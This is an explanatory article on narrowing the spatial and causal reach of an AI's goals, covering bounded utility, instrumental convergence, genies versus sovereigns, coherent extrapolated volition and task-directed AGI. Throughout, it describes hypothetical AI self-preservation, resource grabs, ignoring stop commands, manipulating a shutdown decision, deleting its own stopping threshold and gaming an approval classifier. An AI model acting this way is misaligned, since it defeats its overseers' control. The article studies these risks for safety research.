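# Limiting the spatial and causal reach of an AI's objective

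## What it means to limit the reach of a goal

In AI safety, an "agent" is a system that has goals about the outside world, holds beliefs about that world, and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve its goals (roughly the definition in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025). Goals differ in how much of the world they cover. One agent might aim to fill the universe with paperclips, another to put a single paperclip on a desk before lunch. The reach of an objective is the set of places, times and causal effects that count in judging how well the agent has achieved it. The best-known warnings about advanced AI concern agents whose objectives extend to all places and times. Several researchers have therefore proposed objectives with a narrower reach. Others doubt that the limits would hold, or that an agent limited in this way would still be useful.

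### Goals over all of history and goals over part of it

A world-history h is a complete course of events, past and future. A utility function U gives each history a number, U(h), and the agent ranks histories by that number. For an agent told to make as many paperclips as possible, U(h) might be the total number of paperclips that exist at any time from now on. Every steel mill affects that number, and so does every asteroid that could be turned into one. An event's future light cone is the region of spacetime it could influence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests that an artificial mind could have the sole aim of maximizing paperclips in its future light cone.

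Suppose the order is "one paperclip in this room by noon". Let R be the room between now and noon, and let U(h) be 1 if R contains a paperclip at noon and 0 otherwise. More generally, a restricted utility function has the form U(h) = f(r), where r is the part of h inside R. Any two histories that match inside R get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. For example, if the room contains a paperclip at noon, the history scores 1 whether or not the city outside has burned down.

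Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model this idea in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into n regions, give region i a state sᵢ, and let the agent's utility be the sum U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is constant, because changes there don't affect the total. An objective confined to one room is then a sum in which only that room's term varies.

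Their model scores a history by its final state alone, which is too coarse for some purposes. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, separates preferences about future states from preferences that also depend on what happens along the way. In one example, a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and then a cent to swap it back. If the customer cares only about which pizza ends up on the table, this wastes money. If the customer enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, the money buys something the customer wants. Some limits that people would like to put on an AI, such as "the humans will remain in control", also depend on what happens along the way. An AI could violate this limit by taking control from people now and handing it back much later, and the final state would still look perfectly good.

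However, Byrnes cites Rohin Shah's observation that an agent with preferences over whole histories can show any outward behaviour and still count as maximizing its utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which still fits some utility function. So we can't predict an AI's behaviour just from knowing that it maximizes utility. We also need to know which features of history its utility function depends on, and the function's reach is a large part of that.

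### A ceiling on the score is a different matter

"Bounded utility function" has two meanings, and people who use it in arguments about AI sometimes talk past each other. It can mean a bound on the function's range, so that the score cannot exceed some maximum. Or it can mean a bound on its domain, so that only certain parts of space and time affect the score. (Strictly, the function still takes a whole history as input. It ignores most of it.)

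An objective's range and domain can be limited independently. Let n be the number of paperclips that will ever exist anywhere, and let the score be n/(n+1). The score never reaches 1, so its range has a ceiling. But the agent still ranks any history with more paperclips above any history with fewer, so its objective reaches as far as it would without the ceiling. The ceiling does change the agent's attitude to gambles. Suppose it can have one paperclip for certain, or a 50 per cent chance of a billion and otherwise none. An agent that simply counts paperclips takes the gamble. The agent with the ceiling takes the certain paperclip, because its expected score is 0.5 rather than 0.4999999995. If the score is instead the number of paperclips in this room at noon, the domain is tiny, but the function has no ceiling other than the number of paperclips the room can hold.

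A cap on utility does little by itself to make an agent less ambitious. In a paper on whether agents with unknown goals will tend to seek power, Tarsney assumes a finite set of possible outcomes and can therefore confine every utility to the interval from 0 to 1. Most agents in the model still find power attractive.

A goal can also discount later events, giving them less and less weight but never zero, though this is a poor substitute for a date after which nothing counts. Bostrom concludes that an agent that discounts future resources at an exponential rate would still keep expanding. The discount shrinks the present value of whatever a space probe might collect a hundred million years from now, but it shrinks the present value of the resources used to launch that probe by the same factor.

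### Maximizers and the means they share

An expected utility maximizer weights the score of each possible outcome of a plan by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the plan with the highest total. Suppose the one-paperclip agent can either bend a piece of wire, which succeeds 95% of the time, or order boxes of paperclips from five shops and lock the door against anyone who might tidy up, which succeeds 99.9% of the time. The expected utilities are 0.95 and 0.999, so it chooses the second plan. The trouble this causes other people has no weight, because U does not depend on it. Tarsney stresses that expected utility maximization is an assumption about how an agent chooses its means, and that it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. The assumption is also substantive, and Tarsney is sceptical of the common argument that sufficiently strong optimization must produce agents of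 this kind.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of it in 2008. Bostrom argues that certain instrumental goals improve an agent's chances "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unaltered, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that makes paperclips have completely different final goals, but both do better if they have more computers and nobody switches them off.

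These reasons get stronger as a goal reaches further into the future and across space. Bostrom derives the reason for self-preservation from goals that concern the future, since an agent that is still around then can help to achieve them. The reason lasts for whatever period the goal covers, whether that ends at noon or never. A goal that covers more space likewise gives an agent a use for more resources. Bostrom argues that once an agent can build spacecraft that copy themselves, it can gradually colonize much of the observable universe by building and launching just one, and an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a use for all of it. The likely result is a sphere of infrastructure that grows at some fraction of the speed of light. Human beings, as Bostrom notes, might threaten such an agent, and they are also made of matter it could use.

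Philosophers dispute how strong the thesis is. Tarsney describes two recent sceptics, Gallow and Thorstad. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power among them. Thorstad argues that the existing theorems about power-seeking do not support the alarm people have drawn from them. In Tarsney's own framework, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Tarsney finds that, under several precise definitions of "larger", an agent with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less, but that no such definition ranks every pair of situations.

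It isn't always possible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. In a case with four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, with one sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes just one outcome prefers the first option (an expected utility of 1 against 5/6), while an agent that likes just one outcome prefers the second (1/2 against 1/3). Tarsney thinks convergence is most predictive where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less so in a world of many competitors where seizing power is risky. Bostrom makes a similar concession about agents that face rivals of comparable strength.

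Even so, the thesis is a reason to look for alternatives to the universe-wide maximizer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two. Designers can find a utility function that gives the agent good incentives about the regions where people live, or they can refrain from building powerful autonomous maximizers, an approach the two authors associate with the phrases "limited optimization" and "domesticity". Making the agent indifferent to those regions would not protect them, because in their model an indifferent agent will strip a region for materials whenever that serves its goals.

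### Four things to limit

A designer who wants a paperclip in the room and no trouble outside it can limit which outcomes count, how much else may change, how much effort the agent puts in, or which causal routes it may use. Writers often use words like "limited" or "bounded" for all four, although they work quite differently.

Restricting the outcomes that count means giving the agent the function f(r) from above. This works because the agent is indifferent to the street outside.

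An impact penalty does nearly the reverse. The agent maximizes U(h) − λD, where D measures how far the world has departed from a baseline, such as the world in which the agent did nothing, and λ is the penalty per unit of departure. The agent is not indifferent to the street, since any change there lowers its score. Its objective has an unlimited domain even when the paperclip part does not. A comment on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, warns that if designers do this naively, the agent will reorganize the whole universe to keep its measured impact low.

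Limits on effort change how an AI chooses actions without changing its utility function. A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a threshold, so if the threshold is 0.9, bending the wire is good enough. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a distribution of actions that its designers trust. Arbital calls this family mild optimization and gives the example of an AI that is asked to paint one car pink and stops after painting one, because it is not trying very hard to maximize its car-painting score.

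Causal routes matter when the designer cares how a result comes about. A paperclip may arrive in the room because the agent bent some wire, or because it talked a visitor into fetching one. The designer could count only the effects of bending wire towards the score, but such a restriction is hard to express. One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that preferences over histories cannot capture a person's ability to switch an AI off. An AI that prefers histories in which it shuts down if and only if the switch is pressed has a reason to manipulate the person's decision about pressing it. People want pressing the switch to cause the shutdown, and expressing that requires describing what would have happened otherwise. A baseline of inaction raises the same difficulty, because it is also a history that never took place.

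A designer can use several of these at once. Arbital lists low impact and mild optimization as separate open problems within the larger project of building an AI that carries out limited orders.

### Domesticity, genies and sovereigns

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary for such machines. One of its methods for controlling a superintelligence is domesticity, which Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 14* (2014), describes as giving the AI goals that limit the range of things it wants to interfere with. Bostrom's rationale, in a passage quoted in Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), is that specifying how a superintelligence should behave in the world in general looks extremely difficult, but doing so for one particular situation might be feasible. Designers could therefore try to motivate the system to act "on a small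 scale, within a narrow context", and through only a few kinds of action. This proposal includes three of the limits: small scale concerns how much changes, narrow context concerns which outcomes count, and the restriction on kinds of action concerns causal routes. It does not limit effort, so a domestic agent in this sense could still be a relentless maximizer inside its bounds.

The terms "genie" and "sovereign", also from the book, distinguish AIs by how they receive objectives and how long they pursue them. According to Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. Neither term specifies how far an objective reaches. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is a command, but a genie given it would have no obvious point at which to stop and wait.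 Arbital therefore adds the requirement that each order can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. Conversely, Grace points out that an AI that held an office job and never took over anything would qualify as a sovereign. Bostrom considers the distinction a fine one and thinks each type could more or less emulate the other. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* has a starker category, the autonomous AGI, which neither needs nor accepts further direction once it is running.

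Limiting the reach of a goal restricts what an AI is trying to do, whereas other safety measures restrict what it is able to do. Danaher, following Bostrom, calls the first approach motivation selection and the second capability control. Capability control includes sealing an AI in a room with no network connection, keeping its intelligence and material power down to the level its tasks require, and, in a more exotic proposal on Arbital's list, forbidding it to model human minds in much detail. A paperclip maximizer in a sealed room still has a goal over the whole future and therefore has strong reason to get out, so safety depends on containment. Containment would still be needed if the goal covered only the room because, as Bostrom points out, an agent that cares only about one small space can still have reasons to gather resources outside it, for instance to build defences around that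 space.

The two approaches combine naturally. Grace suggests an AI that is physically trapped and also has no wish to escape. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, usually has both kinds of restraint. Danaher cautions about relying on the AI's motive, because making sure that an answer is correct can itself require vast resources.

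## The case for goals over the whole future

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent has no reason to spare regions its goal doesn't cover. Some writers therefore think the only safe goal for an extremely capable AI is one that covers everything people care about, wherever and whenever it occurs. They think a paperclip maximizer would be disastrous because of what its goal leaves out, and a goal about one paperclip in one room leaves out just as much.

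### A wish about one building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for this in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The essay imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants it to get their mother out of a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the owner shows it a photo of the mother and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, an outcome that scores very well because it moves her away from the centre.

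If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A wish that she end up outside the building has a clear finishing point, but the walls could crumble until the building has no outside, or a rescue worker could carry out her body after the fire. The owner also cares whether she is burned or traumatized, whether the family dog dies, and whether the rescue destroys every copy of a piece by Bach. Each patch to the wish adds one more of these judgements. Yudkowsky thinks that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that a complete description of these judgements would be finite but large.

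The pump also has a regret button, and it avoids futures in which the owner presses it. This does not rule out a future in which a burning beam crushes the owner before they can press the button.

The wish concerns one person, one building and a few minutes, so the example counts against limited goals as well as ambitious ones, though Yudkowsky expects longer-term and wider-ranging wishes to be harder still. The example applies only to powerful wish-granters, because a weak one can't bring about the strange outcomes.

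Some people have cited the essay as a failed prediction that machines would not understand human values, because today's chatbots could explain why nobody wants the building blown up. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky replied that the essay is about how much a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could understand. An AI might know exactly what the owner would have preferred and still choose its actions by the distance from the building.

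Yudkowsky (2004) makes the point in an earlier paper, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by imagining human values as a utility function that sums components U₁(x), U₂(x) and so on up to U₂₄₅(x). Programmers give an AI rough copies of the first ten. The AI then disregards the other 235 entirely and might, for example, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. It would likewise disregard a region whose term in its utility function is constant. This reasoning leaves open whether something besides the goal, such as a limit on side effects, could protect what the goal omits.

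### Coherent extrapolated volition

Nobody knows how to write down an entire human morality, so Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that programmers instead give the AI a procedure for working out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The AI would then act on the result. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everyone and to much harder questions. Yudkowsky describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and had lived together long enough to become better people by our own standards.

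The AI acts only where these improved versions of people would broadly agree. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI prevents that. If people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI does not intervene.

The paper names three things that can make an extrapolation unreliable. Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. All three weaken the case for bringing something about more than they weaken the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky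 thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Agreement also depends on strength of feeling, so a firm preference held by 10% of people might cancel a confused one held by 60%.

CEV has no end date and covers the whole world, but it is meant as a starting point. If people's extrapolated wish is for a different kind of AI, or a constitution, or no AI at all, the system replaces itself or shuts down. This is supposed to allow for moral progress. Arbital asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had programmed a superintelligence. If they had written in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have been stuck with the result. A procedure that follows people's reasons for changing their minds might have prevented this.

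A procedure may also be easier to agree on than an outcome. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to let an AI settle the question from the evidence. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist both accepting CEV, since each expects better-informed people to agree with them.

They would still have to agree on whose wishes count. Arbital proposes counting everyone now alive equally. A commenter on the page objects that this would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so it seems an unlikely way to stop people fighting over AI. People might also turn out to be worse than expected. If 90% of them, even when fully informed, would want a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves, the AI would faithfully carry out something horrible. Arbital tentatively suggests letting the extrapolated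 wishes of the project's contributors veto the result. If they do, the AI repeats the extrapolation, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. If they veto that result too, the AI shuts down.

Even checking the answer causes trouble. Greeks who looked at the output of their own CEV might have overruled it because they were appalled to find no glorious deaths in it, but if they had refused on principle to look, they might have missed a bug that turned the world into paperclips.

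### Bostrom's doubts about genies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also supports the case for wide goals by comparing genies with sovereigns and questioning how much safer the narrower alternative is. A genie's owner can order it to stop or to undo what it has done, whereas a sovereign would carry on despite protests. Bostrom calls this advantage largely illusory. The stop command works if the genie has made a harmless mistake, but if carrying out the previous order has become its final goal, it will ignore attempts to cancel it.

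Waiting for instructions may not add much either. A superintelligent genie that took orders literally might kill its user on first use, so a genie would have to follow the intention behind its orders. But designers could give a sovereign the goal of obeying the spirit of the commands that people would have given a genie, and the two would then behave almost identically. A clever genie could also predict its next command, and Bostrom asks what anyone gains by making it wait. Designers might have the AI describe a plan's likely results and ask for approval, but they could build this preview into a sovereign too. *Superintelligence 15* adds that a preview is of limited use if the AI is wrong about its user's values and doesn't know where, because it has to fit an enormous future into a short summary and won't know which details to mention.

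Physical confinement also works poorly for a genie. Its owner could restrict it to building things inside a sealed volume, perhaps with explosives in the walls, but Bostrom has little confidence that such a barrier would contain a superintelligence with versatile tools and materials. An AI that only supplied blueprints for people to inspect would be easier to contain and nearly as useful.

Two of Bostrom's points favour sovereigns outright. The first is that a genie gives enormous power to whoever commands it, while designers could build a sovereign that gives no person or group special influence and resists attempts to change its agenda. Arbital makes the related point that the makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly during development, while the users of a task-directed AI face it for as long as they use the AI. The second is that an AI that places a peculiarly high value on obeying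 commands, or on having little impact, ranks some outcomes differently from the people it serves. With enough care this needn't matter, but Bostrom thinks one could argue for the principle that designers shouldn't introduce even a small mismatch.

Bostrom leaves open which type is safest overall. If the available precautions were all that mattered, he would rank oracles safest, then genies, then sovereigns. Getting the goal right on the first try matters more for a sovereign than for the other types, while a genie could carry out a change in stages and let people review each one. The stop command is also more useful than his remark about illusion suggests if most failures turn out to be the harmless kind.

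### The demand for open-ended help

An AI that needs constant instructions takes up its owner's time. *Superintelligence 15* points out that a machine takes little effort to oversee if it checks in once a day and does a vast number of tasks in between. If a person has to understand every decision about how it uses its resources, it could become very slow and may lose out to AIs that need less supervision. People therefore have a practical reason to let the AI do more of the planning.

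They will probably go further and ask capable AIs to make things go well for them, or for humanity. It's hard to see how an AI could do this competently, over years, without some view of what a good future looks like. That would be true even if everything turned out wonderfully. The same goes for working out how to make a superintelligence safe, a job that many researchers already hope to give to AI. In its most ambitious form, this means designing the system to which people will then entrust the future. The AI doing the work might influence the world only through its design, but to write that design it would have to decide many questions about what the future should be like.

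A more radical version of the argument holds that capable minds will care about the wider world whether or not anyone asks them to. If people learned that our universe was a simulation on a computer in a larger one, they would immediately care whether anybody was about to switch that computer off, though neither evolution nor experience has prepared them for the question. People seem to apply their values to new possibilities as they appear. A mind with many concerns will also usually have at least a slight reason to prefer one of any two outcomes, so complete indifference to everything outside a room would be unusual.

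This last step is weak evidence about AI because it generalizes from humans, and current AI models mostly stop when they finish a job. How training shapes the span of an AI's goals is an empirical question. The argument from demand is stronger, but it is about what people will build, not whether building it is wise. An AI could also respond to "make things go well" by proposing one limited project at a time. Someone would still have to choose among the projects, and if people tire of choosing and leave it to the AI, the AI would again have long-range aims.

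### Sharing the ideal but not starting with it

Many who accept CEV as an ideal think it would be a terrible first project. Arbital presents it as the best use of a superintelligence only for someone extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal. Terms such as "know more" are vague and full of value judgements. The AI might also first need to learn what people mean by their instructions, in which case CEV would run on top of an instruction-following system, which would run on top of a goal-learning system. Getting all this right the first time seems unlikely.

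An objective that is almost right could still lead to a very bad outcome, depending on where the error lies. Let V(x) be the true value of an option, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let W(x) be the AI's estimate of it. If W is never wrong by more than 0.05, the option with the highest W is at most 0.1 worse than the best available, because the AI can overrate its choice by at most 0.05 and underrate the best option by at most the same amount. Now suppose that W is exactly right for 95% of options and far too high for a few of the rest. An AI that searches for the highest W may well pick one of those few, and the true value of that option could be zero. Bostrom's example is an AI that sets out to fill the universe with pleasure but has the wrong test for which physical processes produce it, so it runs trillions of computations that produce no feeling.

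Proposals for CEV have already contained a mistake of this kind. A proposal on Arbital was to combine people's wishes through a bargaining model of Bostrom's, in which a minority can concentrate its influence on the issues it cares about most. If the bargaining fails, a randomly chosen participant decides everything. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this fallback is dangerous if 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If heaven scores +1, nothing scores 0 and hell scores −100, the random choice gives the other 99% an expected score of at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do better to surrender the entire future in exchange for not being tortured. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random-dictator fallback, and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough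 to implement CEV.

The flaw also shows why an almost-correct goal about people might be worse than a failed attempt at a limited task. An AI that fails at a task involving strawberries might kill everyone as a side effect. An AI that understands that people don't want to die, but little else about them, might keep them alive forever without any sensations. Defenders of CEV think such cases are unlikely. They add that a goal close to human values would include people's wish to be able to correct the AI, which might let people fix the rest of the goal. This hope is reasonable, but nobody knows how close the goal would have to be.

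The other difficulty is time. Once one group can build a generally intelligent AI, others may be only months or a few years behind, and any of them could release something catastrophic. CEV would have to work before then, unless a more limited AI could first hold off the danger. Optimists reply that researchers might develop most of the theory in advance, in simplified settings, and apply it when the technology arrives. Arbital recommends that if general AI is twenty years away or less, developers should plan for a task-directed AI that removes the immediate threat. They could agree beforehand to attempt CEV afterwards.

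*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* sketches a political version of this sequence. The first people with an obedient general AI would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with the AI's help and share the benefits. They would then use the AI to work out how to align a sovereign with human values, and launch one before somebody worse took control. The plan depends on people with extraordinary power giving it up, and Bostrom's worry about genies gives us reason to doubt that they would.

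In an exchange with the researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky put the odds above even that a sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious genie, but he still recommends thinking about sovereigns first. According to Arbital, moving to a task-directed AI might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. People who begin with the easier-looking version tend to dismiss problems too early. Yudkowsky advises listing everything that could go wrong with an AI left to run the future, then checking whether the limited design actually makes each problem easier.

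## Tasks that a bounded effort can complete

Yudkowsky's limited design is a task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence), a genie whose orders are all limited in scope. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the aim as an AI that you can ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink and that will *just* paint the cars. The job is enormous, but it has an end. The AI shouldn't paint everything pink in case some of it counts as a car, or use cheap white paint under pink lights. If it builds self-copying machines to do the painting, they have to stop when the cars are finished, and an abort button has to switch them off along with the AI. The AI should also ask its user before it develops new technology or takes over more resources for the job.

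Arbital gives four reasons why such an AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. First, it can ask its user questions before and during the work, provided it notices that something is unclear. Second, it needs less power. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, while an AI that paints cars only has to be good enough to paint cars. Third, its work ends. Fourth, its designers have less to explain to it. Describing "cure cancer" in a way that rules out dead patients and other side effects is hard, but may be easier than describing everything people value. The drawback Arbital acknowledges is the continuing temptation for whoever gives the orders.

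### The cauldron

All of this depends on giving the AI the right kind of orders. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" obviously isn't a task in this sense. Some goals that look modest aren't either, because limited work can't satisfy them as fully as possible.

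The standard example comes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick is an expected utility maximizer with this utility function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and U = 0 otherwise.

This goal concerns one cauldron, and nothing after 1 p.m. counts. The score can't exceed 1, and a few buckets of water should be enough to reach it.

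At a quarter past twelve the cauldron looks full. However, the broomstick's camera might be faulty, or its memory of the last few minutes might be corrupt. Cromwell's rule is the principle that a reasoner shouldn't assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that evidence could bear on, so the broomstick's probability of success stays below 1. Say it is 0.999. Stopping now has an expected utility of 0.999. Another bucket would help in some of the unlikely cases where the cauldron is really half empty, and might raise the figure to 0.9995. A second camera might raise it to 0.9999. The water on the floor has no effect on U. So there is a series of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the one before, with

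E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < … < 1.

A full cauldron gives the broomstick maximum utility, but its *expected* utility always stays below that maximum. It can always do slightly better by trying harder, so it tries as hard as it can.

Arbital fixes this by making the broomstick a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95. Because U is either 0 or 1, the broomstick now accepts any policy with at least a 95% chance of success. A policy that scores 0.9999 is no more acceptable than one that scores 0.96, so the broomstick no longer has an endless series of better policies to pursue. It can find a plan that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carry it out and stop. Arbital considers this a task "as far as we know".

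The rule sets a minimum chance of success but no limit on effort, so flooding the whole workshop also meets the 95% threshold. The broomstick could even fill the cauldron neatly and then destroy the world at five past one. A modest plan is good enough under this rule, but the AI has no reason to prefer it to an extravagant one. Arbital leaves that problem to mild optimization and impact penalties.

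### Checking for ever

Bostrom had noticed the same problem in 2012 with an AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips. The forum post *A Little Puzzle about Termination* starts from his example. Once a maximizer has made the paperclips, it can use spare resources to test whether there are 32 and whether they meet the specifications, fix anything that is wrong, and test again. Each round adds less expected utility than the last, but it always adds some, so the AI keeps testing, and gathering resources for more tests, unless some other action has a higher expected utility.

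In Bostrom's book, the AI's target is a million paperclips. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that a range such as 800,000 to 1.5 million doesn't help, because the AI can't be certain that the true number falls inside it. Bostrom imagines the AI building a huge computer to think through obscure ways it might have failed. Problems of pure logic have the same difficulty. A commenter on the forum post points out that an AI asked for pi to ten decimal places could keep doubting its own arithmetic.

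According to *Superintelligence*, such an AI has no reason to stop unless its motivation system is "of a special kind" or its goal includes a penalty for wide-ranging effects. The 95% rule is one such motivation system. Bostrom is still not satisfied, because nothing guarantees that the AI will reach 95% by a method that people would find natural, which is the same problem as in the flooded workshop. Danaher is unsure what to make of this, because the possibilities are far-fetched, but it's hard to say how far-fetched a possibility has to be before we can ignore it when the agent is a superintelligence.

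According to the forum post, an AI that has to be 95% sure of success doesn't also need to be certain that it is 95% sure. A program that halts when its stored estimate passes 0.95 will halt whether or not it also assesses that estimate. But it matters where the designers put the threshold. If they write it into the utility function, being confident raises the AI's utility, and the AI could become confident by tampering with its own beliefs. If they put it in the main loop of a program that otherwise maximizes the chance of success, an AI that can rewrite itself has a reason to delete it.

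A recent objection to "over-verification" is that sane people don't check things endlessly. Someone who has locked the front door might go back to check it once and then start cooking dinner. People have many aims, and time spent checking on one is lost to the others. An AI with several aims might likewise find that endless checking sets back its other aims more than it helps the one being checked.

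Giving an AI several aims is not enough to limit its effort if the aims don't conflict. An AI whose goals are to get a designer suit, a handbag and a watch might get all three and then keep checking whether any of them is fake, because it has nothing else to do.

The objection is weaker when the AI has a single goal. Suppose its only goal is to have made 32 paperclips at some point, and it thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it has failed. If it has succeeded, nothing that happens later can lower its score. If it has failed, another check might reveal the mistake and let the AI correct it. With a 50% chance of that, the check adds 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to its expected utility, while halting adds nothing. The risk of a war with humanity gives the AI a reason to check discreetly, since a war might interfere with the repairs, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to stop, because any checking is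 still better than none by its own measure.

The objection is stronger for a goal that repeats, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. If the AI seized the world's computers to recount this year's batch, people might fight back, which would endanger next year's. After thousands of recounts, the danger from people will probably be much greater than the danger of a miscount, so the AI leaves the computers alone. This assumes that people could put up some resistance and that the AI has no quieter way to get more resources. A goal that repeats every year without end also gives the AI a permanent reason to protect itself.

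A deadline is a better solution. Checking raises the expected score only if the AI could still fix whatever it found. If the cauldron must be full by 1 p.m., the broomstick has no reason to check it afterwards, because it can no longer change the result. The wording of the deadline matters, though. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It won't begin by making itself smarter or hoarding resources, because that would delay the milk. But if the delivery has somehow failed, late milk is still better than none, so the AI could keep checking afterwards. A goal of delivering the milk within the next ten minutes would give it no reason to check after that time.

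*Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, makes the related point that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make it less worthwhile to build infrastructure before starting on the job. But a deadline doesn't limit effort before it. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even agents with randomly chosen desires have some bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and a broomstick that could do an extraordinary amount in 45 minutes would have a reason to do all of it. A threshold deals with that part of the problem. A penalty for effort, which several readers of the forum post suggest, would too. If each bucket reduces utility by 0.001, the one that raises the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9995 is no longer worth carrying. The penalty would also have to cover any work that the AI gets other agents to do.

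### Limits on every part of the machine

A bounded goal for the main program isn't enough if one of its subroutines has an open-ended goal. Suppose the broomstick follows the 95% rule but measures the water level with a subroutine designed to be as accurate as possible. Another camera or a faster processor could always make the measurement more accurate, so there is again an endless series of improvements to make, even though a quick look would have been enough for the main program. Arbital gives the example of a subprocess designed to improve the AI's memory efficiency as far as possible.

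In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky wants the AI to try only a bounded amount "at every level of internal organization". This is difficult because the incentive to become more capable arises throughout the system, and designers would have to remove it everywhere. They also can't install a strong module for thinking about cars and a weak one for thinking about planes, since a general intelligence isn't built from separate modules like these. Yudkowsky also objects to proposals to leave out "drive" or "emotion", because a standard expected utility maximizer has no separate part that makes it ambitious.

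He would rather have an AI that never runs a dangerous search than one that runs it and hopefully returns a harmless answer. A broomstick designed this way might consider only methods that involve buckets, and need its owner's permission before searching every field from plumbing to nanotechnology.

### Asking the user or predicting the user

In an exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether asking the user is worth the time it takes. Yudkowsky's genie gets its short-term goals from people, who do the long-range thinking. It lets them check its plan, then carries the plan out with as little unnecessary impact as it can. Christiano prefers "act-based" agents, which work out for themselves what the user would want or approve of at each step.

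Christiano isolates the difference by turning any genie that behaves safely under human supervision into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the original would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with some small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the person's answer and acts on it. Christiano's weaker claim is that the pseudo-genie won't fail catastrophically unless it makes a wrong prediction or the original genie would have failed too. His stronger claim is that, if the human behaves sensibly, the wrong prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He sets aside the possibility that the AI might make bizarre predictions because it suspects it is in a simulation where something hostile is about to replace the human.

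Christiano thinks the real genie would be at an enormous disadvantage, because people have to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision. The disadvantage grows if people need advice from other AIs to make those decisions, since the advisers need human decisions too. If each decision required ten more from the people supervising the advisers, a single order would require a thousand decisions at the third layer.

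Christiano also expects most wrong predictions to be harmless. Even without a subtle theory of human values, a pseudo-genie wouldn't predict that he will order something that would foreseeably kill him. Its ordinary mistakes would produce things that people don't quite want, until somebody corrects them. He thinks a classifier could also catch most instructions that a person would vigorously object to, if it flagged any instruction with even a 1% chance of such an objection.

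Yudkowsky worries that even if an AI correctly predicts what its user would accept, a hard search for acceptable proposals might find one that the user would accept by mistake and that would kill them. Christiano agrees that optimizing plans to get past the classifier would be dangerous, but says his design should never do that, because it applies the classifier to predictions of what a person would say.

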